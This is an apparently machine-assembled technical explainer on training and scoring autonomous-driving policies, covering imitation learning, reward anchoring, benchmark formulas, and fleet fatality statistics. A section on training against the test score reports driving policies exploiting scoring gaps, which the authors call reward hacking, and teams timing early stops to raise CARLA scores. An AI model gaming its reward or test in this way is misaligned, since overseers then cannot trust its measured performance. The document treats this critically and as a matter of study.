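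Emergencies also have little influence on the average loss because they are rare. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that most frames in a driving log show smooth lane keeping at a nearly constant speed. If one recorded moment in 100,000 is an emergency and the policy gives the right response a probability of 1%, that moment adds about 0.00005 to the average loss. Raising the probability of the recorded action on ordinary frames from 0.9 to 0.9001 lowers the average loss by about twice that amount.

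Small errors can also build up once the policy drives by itself. Suppose a ten-second drive has 100 steps and the policy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000. If it always recovers at once, it makes an average of about 0.1 wrong steps per drive. If a mistake takes it into situations that the recordings don't cover and it never recovers, the average is about 5, and doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the policy's inability to get back on track.

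A common remedy, called DAgger, lets the policy drive and asks an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. The policy then trains on those answers, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reports that in theory this does not help in the worst case, but also lists many experiments in which it did help. Asking a person to label thousands of near-crashes is slow, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a policy trained on rewards as the expert.

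### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the driver's actions accurately for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light alone. When it then drives the car itself, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

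The car's own past motion can mislead a policy in the same way, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared a policy that received the car's recent positions with one that did not. The first predicted unseen human driving better, but it covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation). *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related failure in which a stopped car stays stopped, because stationary cars in the recordings usually stayed stationary.

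More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the misleading cue predicts the driver's action in those too. A good score does not rule the problem out either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that systems can achieve competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions.

One remedy is to hide the suspect input some of the time. ChauffeurNet, an imitation system described in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), randomly drops the car's past motion during training. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that produces the best driving, either by running the policy or by asking an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* finds that each form of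 the problem has so far needed either its own fix or expensive expert help.

### Adding a reward

A reward can supply the information about consequences that imitation lacks. At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise a weighted sum of the two objectives:

E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ].

The first average covers the policy's own simulated drives, and the second covers recordings from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The reward subtracted points only when the car came within a metre of another road user or the road's edge, and the policy had to learn everything else by imitation.

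On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined policy crashed or left the road in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the best policy trained by imitation alone and 4.3% for one trained on the reward alone. But across all scenes, the imitation policy failed about as often as the combined one (2.5% against 2.8%) and made more progress. The reward therefore helped mainly in difficult situations, where the recordings contained fewer examples.

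### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues use far less human data. Their policy learns mainly from self-play, using the simple reward described earlier (+1 for arriving, −1 for a collision or leaving the road).

They first fit a separate network, the anchor, to a small set of human recordings by behaviour cloning, and then freeze it. A new policy starts from random weights and trains in self-play to minimise

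loss = PPO loss + λ E[ D(h ‖ π) ], where D(h ‖ π) = Σ h(a) log[ h(a) / π(a) ].

Here h(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the policy's probability for it, and the sum runs over all actions. D is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the anchor and the policy give every action the same probability. The weight λ is 0.075. If the anchor gives waiting at a junction a probability of 0.9, D is 0.37 for a policy that waits half the time and 3.8 for one that waits 1% of the time.

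The penalty is averaged over situations that arise in self-play, so it also applies where no human recording exists. Like other penalties that compare only actions, it might miss a gradual departure from human driving.

Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. The researchers then tested the policies in 10,000 unseen nine-second scenes from Waymo's data. In each scene, a policy controlled one car while everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as that car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

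| Training | Human recordings | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Reward and anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Reward and anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Reward and anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Reward and anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
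| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of recordings, at-fault collisions fell by about two-thirds. But cars left the road about twice as often, so the share of clean arrivals barely changed with 30 minutes of recordings. Some of the increase in leaving the road may come from copying the recordings, because replaying the human drivers' own paths in the simulator also counted as leaving the road in roughly 1% of scenes. SMART, a large traffic model, has a low figure in the last column mainly because it often failed to reach the destination.

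The remaining collisions were also milder. The share with a delta-v above 15 mph (24 km/h), where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Combined with the drop in at-fault collisions, this reduced severe collisions from about 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes. With so few severe collisions left, the exact percentage is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The highest delta-v fell from 53 to 26 km/h.

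### Why the reward alone made cars hurry

The policy trained only on the reward finished a scene in an average of 38 steps (3.8 seconds), compared with 64 steps (6.4 seconds) for the policy with an anchor. Each destination was where the recorded driver was at the end of a scene lasting up to nine seconds, so both policies were faster than the human drivers.

Discounting largely explains the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an arrival after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and one after 64 steps only 0.53. If the slower drive never crashes, and a crash on the faster one happens just before arrival and ends the trip, the faster drive has the higher expected return unless it crashes more than about 11% of the time. The reward has no terms for comfort, speed limits or leaving room for others, so it gives the car no other reason to slow down.

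Cornelisse and colleagues observe that people usually want to arrive on time, but not as early as possible. In their videos, the policy with an anchor kept more distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. It also stayed closer to the recorded driver's progress along the route, with an average error of 5.6 metres, compared with 13.3 metres for the policy without an anchor.

A less severe discount or a few more reward terms might also have made the driving less hurried. The researchers kept the reward minimal to isolate the effect of the human data, and did not compare their method with a carefully designed reward such as Gigaflow's. Their results show that a little human data can improve a poor reward, but not how much it would add to a good one.

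### How far the result extends

Recorded road users are a weak substitute for people because they cannot react. Some drive into the tested car from behind, and others cut in so abruptly that the tested car could not avoid a collision. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies against recorded traffic, at-fault collisions fell further, to 0.2–0.3%, but those policies did worse when driving among copies of themselves. The test therefore partly measures how well a policy is adapted to traffic that never reacts. They also ran tests in which other cars followed the IDM, and say it is an open question whether either kind of test predicts driving on real roads.

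On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies that used at least 30 minutes of human data. The policy trained on the reward alone had a rate of 4.9%, so the human data still helped. SMART, with 52 days of recordings, had a rate of 2.7%, so the policies that combined human data with the reward largely lost their advantage over imitation in these scenes.

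The figure of 30 minutes also leaves out the maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes that were used to train the best policies. With only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%, with or without an anchor. Maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but a developer with only half an hour of recordings could not reproduce the result.

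With 30 minutes of data, the anchor itself completed only 37% of scenes without a collision or leaving the road. The reward evidently corrected many of the anchor's errors, but the researchers do not know exactly how, or how poor an anchor can be before it stops helping.

### Anchoring to a large model of traffic

*SPACeR* uses a much stronger anchor, a model trained on Waymo's full set of recordings. The model receives the whole scene as input and assigns a probability to every possible action of every road user, while the policy receives only its own surroundings. The policy is about 50 times smaller than the model and runs about ten times as fast.

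*SPACeR* adds α log h(a) to the reward for each action, where h is the model's probabilities, and subtracts β D(π ‖ h) from the training objective. α and β are weights. Cornelisse and colleagues use D(h ‖ π) instead, which changes what the penalty discourages. If the model would go or wait with equal probability at a gap in traffic, but the policy waits 99% of the time, D(h ‖ π) is 1.61 and D(π ‖ h) is 0.64. If the model waits 99% of the time and the policy goes half the time, the two values swap. Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty is therefore larger when the policy drops a common human response, while *SPACeR*'s is larger when the policy often does something people rarely do.

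On Waymo's scale of realism from 0 to 1, a policy trained on the task reward alone scored 0.70. Adding the term α log h(a) gave 0.69, because this term pushes the policy towards the single most likely action when several may be reasonable. Adding the KL divergence instead gave 0.73. The researchers then also removed the reward for reaching the destination, which had encouraged cars to accelerate unnaturally, but kept the penalties for crashing and leaving the road. This raised the score to 0.74.

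Part of the model's advantage was unnecessary. An anchor with a tenth of the parameters and a realism score of 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. This agrees with Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a policy can become much better than its anchor.

However, realism is an incomplete measure of success. *SPACeR* reports that a car scored lower on the scale for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. If sensor noise makes a recording appear to contain a collision, policies that repeat the collision score higher. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART was the most realistic system but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the best policies with an anchor.

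### Learning the reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain a driver's actions, instead of copying them. Suppose a driver waits 6 seconds for a larger gap in traffic, but on another day takes a small gap when the next large one is 10 seconds away. If the driver is consistent, the penalty for using a small gap is between 6 and 10 seconds of travel time. Shi and Knox ask people about such trade-offs directly, whereas this method infers them from driving. Usually, more than one reward fits the same driving. For example, a reward of 0 for everything fits any recording, because every way of driving then scores equally well.

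A related method, adversarial imitation, trains a second network to distinguish human drives from the policy's, and rewards the policy for drives that the network classifies as human. Because the policy practises in a simulator, it can learn to recover from its own errors. A policy trained this way performed best among the imitation-only policies in Lu and colleagues' tests. But in a sample of 80 difficult scenes, it clipped objects with the side of the car 16 times, compared with 8 for the policy that combined imitation with an explicit reward. The researchers suspect that without an explicit penalty, a slight collision in an otherwise realistic drive barely lowers the policy's reward.

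People can also compare pairs of drives. A common model assumes that a rater prefers drive A to drive B with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B))),

where G is the return under the reward being learned. If raters choose A 88% of the time, its return should be about 2 points higher. Training adjusts a reward network until its returns match the raters' choices, and a policy can then train on that reward.

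Causal confusion can affect this network too. If every drive that raters reject is both fast and jerky, the network may learn to penalise speed alone. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learned rewards relied on the wrong causes even after training on many comparisons. Raters also have trouble judging rare dangers, because an overtaking manoeuvre that causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts looks safe in nearly every video.

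### Speeding and other inherited habits

Behaviour cloning's loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If drivers roll through a stop sign on 30% of recorded approaches, a perfect imitator does so 30% of the time too. An anchor also moves a policy towards the frequencies in the data. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward has no term for speed limits, so whether their cars obey the limits depends mainly on the human recordings.

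*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) measured how well a policy trained on demonstrations followed the UK Highway Code. The policy handled speed well in common conditions, but on icy roads it obeyed the safe-speed rule only 43.6% of the time. It kept a safe following distance in 75% to 87% of cases. The researchers attribute the violations to the demonstrations, which sometimes broke the rules. Further training with a reward for compliance raised the icy-road figure to 100%.

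On public roads, it is often harder to establish why a car broke a traffic rule. A car might speed because it learned to from people, because it misread a sign or because engineers allowed it. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports on a study in which Tesla's driving software exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs. In October 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. Its opening notice (NHTSA, 2026) lists no crashes and reaches no conclusion.

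Many drivers roll through stop signs, but that was evidently not enough to make the habit acceptable in software when Tesla deliberately included it. Tesla's "rolling stop" function let cars pass through all-way stop junctions without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) dates the function to a software release in October 2020. Tesla met the regulator, NHTSA, twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function through a recall, which covered up to 53,822 vehicles according to NHTSA.

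Developers can limit what a policy inherits by choosing whose driving it copies. Cornelisse and colleagues used only recordings of Waymo's own cars driven by experts, partly because they could not vouch for the other drivers on the road. *RedLight-VLA* keeps ordinary recordings but gives rare manoeuvres more weight in training, and trains the network to output the state of traffic lights and stop lines. That should help when a policy fails to account for a rule, but not when the recorded drivers chose to break it. In those cases, developers need to reward compliance or write explicit limits on the policy's actions.

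Training can also leave out human trajectories altogether. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, first trains a policy on a reward that covers safety, compliance and comfort, then trains a camera-based planner to copy that policy. Recordings supply only the scenes and destinations. The planner scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded scenes, where the human drivers' trajectories score 94.8. However, the component that chooses among its proposed trajectories was trained on the benchmark's scoring formula, so the half-point lead is weak evidence that the planner drives better than people.

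## Choosing scores for simulator tests

Benchmark designers choose the terms and weights in the formula for a score such as NAVSIM's, much as reward designers do for a reward. The same drive can therefore earn full marks on one benchmark and zero on another. Anyone who relies on a score needs to know which drives it ranks higher.

### CARLA's driving score

CARLA's public leaderboard sends a car along set routes and gives each one a driving score from 0 to 100. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as

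driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ).

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is a coefficient for that type. The previous version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied R by a fixed factor for each infraction. The scores below are for a car that completes its route.

| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient | One infraction, new score | Three infractions, old score | Three infractions, new score |
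|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 13 | 25 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 59 | 22 | 32 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71 | 34 | 45 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 | 51 | 57 |

Suppose one car hits a pedestrian and carries on to its destination. Its route completion, R, is 100 and its infraction penalty, P, is ½, so it scores 50. Another car meets something it can't handle after 40% of the route and stops safely. CARLA ends the route after 180 seconds of inactivity, and the car scores 40. The car that hit the pedestrian ranks higher, and the stopped car would have needed to complete more than half the route to beat it.

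The same arithmetic gives the amount of risk that the score rewards. Take a car that has completed a share x of its route without an infraction and has a probability p of hitting one pedestrian if it continues to the end. Stopping gives 100x points, while continuing gives 100 − 50p on average, so continuing scores higher whenever

p < 2(1 − x).

After 60% of the route, any collision risk below 80% is worth taking, and even after 90%, a risk of up to 20% is still worth taking. Because the score never falls below 0, a car never ranks below one that stays parked, however often it crashes, so the score has no indifference point in the sense used earlier for rewards.

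According to *DriveDPO* (2025), the Bench2Drive benchmark also reports a success rate, which counts a drive only if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation. This gives no credit for finishing after a collision, but it also gives none for stopping safely short of the destination, so the success rate cannot distinguish the two.

CARLA changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every fifth of a route. Under the old formula, its score peaked at 14.4 after 40% of the route and fell to 7.8 by the end, so stopping early gave it a higher score. Under the new formula, its score rises throughout, from 11.8 after the first fifth to 22.2 at the end. However, the new formula penalizes repeated collisions less. A car that finishes after hitting three pedestrians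 scores twice what it did before.

### The same drives under other formulas

nuPlan tests much shorter drives, and its closed-loop score multiplies several pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average:

A simulator test can be scored by multiplying four terms (no at-fault collision, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making enough progress) by a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

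Each term lies between 0 and 1. Motional, the company that built the benchmark, gives the thresholds in its *nuplan-devkit* documentation. For example, a car fails the comfort term if it brakes harder than 4.05 m/s², and fails the progress check if it covers less than 20% of the distance the recorded human driver covered.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores four-second plans with a shorter version of this formula. It multiplies the checks for collisions and leaving the road by (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12. The benchmark's second version, whose formula appears in *DriveWLA* (2026), also multiplies by checks for driving direction and red lights, and averages more terms.

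The table applies these formulas to five invented drives, each with full marks on everything not mentioned. The tests differ in length, so "40%" means 40% of the route in CARLA and 40% of the reference distance in the others.

| Drive | CARLA | nuPlan | NAVSIM, version 1 | NAVSIM, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian, then finishes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops safely after 40% | 40 | 81 | 75 | 81 |
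| Stops safely after 10% | 10 | 0 | 63 | 72 |
| Runs a red light without a crash | 71 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Brakes hard for the red light | 100 | 88 | 83 | 88 |

nuPlan ranks the safe stop after 40% far above hitting a pedestrian, the reverse of CARLA's order. But it gives a car that stops after 10% the same zero as one that hits someone.

Benchmarks differ most clearly in how they score running a red light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who tested one policy on several benchmarks, call the benchmarks' definitions of good driving "distinct and sometimes contradictory". They point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle. Under CARLA's scoring at the time, a completed route scored 70 with one red-light violation and 60 with one vehicle collision. In nuPlan, running the light can improve the score, because the score doesn't count the violation but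 penalises hard braking and rewards progress.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they tried a red-light term but left it out because errors in the data's traffic-light labels often made it look as if the human driver had run a red light. Version 2 of NAVSIM handles these errors with a filter that automatically passes the tested policy on any check where the human driver scores zero. The filter removes many false violations, but it also excuses the policy in any scene where the human really did run the light.

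On NAVSIM, recorded human drivers score 94.8. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and lose points almost entirely on progress. They average 87.5% on progress because the formula compares the distance they cover with that of PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparison. A policy that makes few other mistakes can therefore beat the human score by driving slightly further in four seconds. *DriveZero*'s half-point lead over human drivers could come entirely from this extra distance.

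### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives a policy a recorded scene and compares the policy's plan with what the human driver did. The plan is never carried out, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions. Suppose the recorded driver pulled out to pass a stopped van. A policy that waits safely behind the van gets a large error because it ends up many metres from the recorded position, while one that copies the driver's path half a metre too close gets a small error even though it would clip the van.

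Easy scenes make the problem worse. According to *NAVSIM*, about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a common test dataset, involve simple straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, with no camera images, matched the best displacement errors there. Even under the paper's own formula, a car that simply held its speed and heading scored 79 on unfiltered recordings, against 91 for human drivers. The researchers then removed scenes where this car scored above 80, along with scenes where the human scored below 80, mostly because of faulty data. On the remaining scenes, the same two drivers scored 22 and 95, so the choice of scenes did far more than the formula to separate them.

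Closed-loop tests, unlike open-loop ones, expose the policy to its own errors. NAVSIM falls between the two. The policy makes one plan from real camera images, and a simulator follows that plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Because the policy plans only once, the simulator doesn't have to generate new images as the car moves. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that the result describes a single plan against a fixed future, not extended driving among road users who react.

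The NAVSIM researchers checked this compromise by running 151 planners on 396 scenarios in both NAVSIM's test and nuPlan's closed-loop test. For every type of planner, NAVSIM's score correlated better with the closed-loop score than a displacement-based score did. They warn that a high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving, and they recommend CARLA as a complement.

Closed-loop tests depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long and include staged events, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. Scenes in nuPlan and Waymax last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres. In both, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model control other cars, which follow lane centres in nuPlan and recorded human paths in Waymax. *DriveZero* uses self-play to prepare its policy for real roads, but found that self-play helped little on nuPlan. The paper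 attributes this to the benchmark's traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction. If this is right, a team that chose its training method by nuPlan score would discard self-play.

### Which collisions count

nuPlan and NAVSIM count only at-fault collisions, because recorded road users cannot react to the tested car. In nuPlan, the tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits a moving road user, or if it has a side collision while not fully inside one lane. NAVSIM also counts side collisions at intersections. Neither counts collisions while the car is stopped or collisions in which another vehicle hits it from behind.

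These rules excuse some bad driving. A car that stops on a motorway for no reason loses points for comfort and progress, but the score records no collision if the vehicle behind hits it. Policies also gain little from monitoring the road behind them. The NAVSIM researchers suspect that this is why a system with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, almost the same as systems with cameras all round or a laser scanner (83.4 to 84.0).

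Counting all collisions instead of only at-fault ones can reverse a ranking. In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, adding ten minutes of recorded human driving lowered the rate of at-fault collisions but raised the rate of all collisions.

A score that counts every collision includes many that the tested car didn't cause. According to the Gigaflow policy's developers, this was true of nearly all its collisions in Waymax and all 15 in nuPlan. They attribute nine of the nuPlan collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two to other vehicles running red lights. A general rule about bumpers and lanes can't reliably distinguish such cases.

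None of these scores accounts for how hard the car hits. nuPlan's software records the loss of velocity in each at-fault collision, separately for people, vehicles and objects, but the score uses only the number of collisions. A policy that brakes from 50 km/h to 5 km/h before hitting a pedestrian gets the same zero as one that does not brake. CARLA's coefficients depend on what the car hits, not on the car's speed.

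### Scores from human raters

Formulas based on collisions require the position of every object, which is hard to determine for a flock of birds or a falling scooter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases Waymo's end-to-end driving challenge on human judgement. Its 4,021 scenes are of a kind that makes up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For each scored scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second trajectories and grade them from 0 to 10. A trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

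The rater feedback score measures how closely a policy's plan follows one of these trajectories. At 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds, each trajectory with grade s contributes

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where d is the plan's distance from the trajectory divided by the permitted distance, taking the larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios. At 11 m/s or more, the plan may be 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds. The score takes the best of the three trajectories at each moment, averages the two moments and raises any result below 4 to 4.

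Suppose a plan runs 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory graded 10 and is far from the other two graded trajectories. At 3 seconds, d is 1.5 and the plan gets 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. At 5 seconds, the plan is within the limit and gets 10. Its score is the average of the two, 6.6.

This method can accept several good responses to one scene, including leaving the road to avoid an emergency. Among 19 entries to the challenge, the score was only loosely related to displacement error, and one entry with one of the lowest errors scored below most others. But the score is still open-loop, because simulating realistic sensor data would have taken too many resources. The minimum score is 4, so a plan that swerves into a crowd gets the same score as a harmless one that no rater happened to draw. On the basic scale, a trajectory with a single safety fault gets 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly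 and makes slow progress.

### Training on the test score

Teams tend to train on the score they will be judged by. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge trained its network to predict the parts of the score for many candidate trajectories and used those predictions to choose one. It scored 91.3, against 83.9 for the system it extended. Xu and colleagues report a similar effect in Waymo's challenge, where reinforcement learning helped an entry rewarded on the rater score much more than one rewarded on displacement error. The two entries also used different training data, which may explain part of the difference.

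A higher score after such training can mean better driving, but it can also mean that the policy has found what the formula overlooks. In May 2026, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two such gaps in the rater score:

- It checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path in between can be erratic.
- It takes the best match among the three graded trajectories, so a policy can settle for whichever well-graded one is easiest to imitate.

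They kept the official score for testing but changed the reward. The new reward checks the plan at each second from 1 to 5 and uses a weighted sum over all three trajectories instead of the best match. A trajectory with grade y gets a weight proportional to e^(τy), where τ sets how strongly the weights favour high grades.

Suppose the grades are 10, 8 and 5 and the trajectories are far apart. With τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. A plan that follows the best trajectory gets a reward of 0.56 × 10 = 5.6, and one that follows the second gets 0.31 × 8 = 2.5. Under the official score they would get 10 and 8, so the altered reward pushes the policy much more strongly toward the better response.

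The researchers trained on 338 graded scenes and tested on 100 others. For each training scene, the policy proposed 16 plans, two for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning or slowing down. Training then made the plans with above-average rewards more likely. Before this training, the policy scored 7.70 on the test scenes.

| Reward used in training | Best official score on the 100 test scenes |
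|---|---|
| Official rater score | 7.99 |
| Official score, checked every second | 7.97 |
| Weighted sum, checked at 3 and 5 seconds (τ = 1) | 8.15 |
| Weighted sum, checked every second (τ = 1) | 8.13 |
| Weighted sum, checked every second (τ = 0.3) | 8.21 |
| Equal weights, checked every second | 7.83 |

More than half of the gain, 0.29 out of 0.52 points, came from training on the official score as it stood. Replacing the best match added most of the rest. The extra checks made almost no difference, but the official score ignores the moments they cover, so this test could hardly have shown a benefit. The researchers used the test scenes to pick the best point in each training run, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

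In one variant, all 16 plans for a scene used the same predicted manoeuvre. The score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while the score on the test scenes fell from its peak of 7.86. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, but it could equally be ordinary overfitting, in which a policy learns the particular training scenes too closely. New scenes reveal overfitting, but detecting a gap in the scoring formula takes a different measure, because a plan that exploits the gap can score just as well on new scenes.

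### A checklist for choosing scores

- Rank a few invented drives before running any tests, including a collision followed by an arrival, a safe stop and a red-light violation. If the score puts them in an unacceptable order, change the score or add a limit that no amount of progress can offset.
- Report crashes separately from the overall score, divided into people, vehicles and objects. Give both the total and the at-fault number, and state the rule for fault.
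- Report severity for each crash, preferably as delta-v for the person most at risk. An average over all crashes can hide a few very severe ones.
- Run closed-loop tests with more than one kind of traffic, such as recorded, rule-based and learned road users. A policy that does well with only one kind may have adapted to its quirks.
- Include a car that holds its speed and heading as a baseline. If it scores well, the scenes are too easy to show much about the policy.
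- Keep at least one measure out of training, and out of the choice between versions of the policy. It should use a different formula, since new scenes alone leave the old formula's gaps in place.
- Inspect failures by hand, including the collisions that the fault rule excludes. Someone outside the development team should judge a sample of them, and publishing the videos lets others check the verdicts.

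## Judging cars on the road by their fatal crashes

The scoring formula can change how two policies rank in a simulator, but a death on the road counts under any formula. However, deaths are so rare that even a large fleet must drive for years before anyone can compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a driverless fleet has this same underlying rate, λ, and each death is independent of the others. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and the probability of driving n miles without one is

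P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

To show at 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than this, n has to be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would get through without a death at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

With the 2025 rate, n is about 272 million miles (438 million km). A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take about seven and a half years. Every death along the way lengthens the test:

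| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million miles |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million miles |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million miles |

A fleet can fail this test even if it is much safer than human drivers. A fleet whose true fatality rate is half the human rate has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and one whose true rate is a fifth of the human rate has only a 55% chance.

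The target also changes over time. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. But first-quarter rates tend to be lower than full-year rates. In 2014, for example, the rate was 0.99 for the first quarter and 1.08 for the whole year, according to the tables in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The National Safety Council, a non-profit that makes its own count, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

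A bigger difficulty is that the national rate covers rural highways, old cars and drunk drivers, while driverless taxis mostly drive on city streets. A company will also replace its software many times over seven years, so a record without deaths would mostly describe versions no longer in use.

### What developers measure instead

Developers therefore count events that happen more often than deaths. The table applies the 3/λ rule to the human-driver rates that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates.

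| Event | Human rate per million miles | Distance needed without one | What the measure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million miles | Police judge the severity of injuries consistently |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million miles | Airbags in different cars respond to similar impacts |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million miles | Researchers can estimate how many human crashes go unreported |

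Using any of these to judge fatal risk also assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with less serious outcomes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The remaining crashes would have to be more than five times as likely to kill someone for deaths to rise above the human level. That seems unlikely for a whole fleet, but it could happen if the software had one dangerous fault, such as failing to detect people when the car is moving at high speed. Airbag deployments are a poor measure of the danger to people outside the car, because hitting a pedestrian may not set off an airbag.

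Another approach is to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers and put the software in one driver's place. Waymo did this in simulation with crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This assumes that the reconstructions are accurate and that the remaining driver would have behaved the same way. Because human drivers had caused every crash in the sample, the method cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

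Delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, separates scrapes from dangerous collisions. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. There is no reliable comparable figure for human drivers.

### Waymo's mileage and crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. This is almost exactly the distance that a fleet with no deaths would need to drive in the calculation. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, so some are approximate.

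| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
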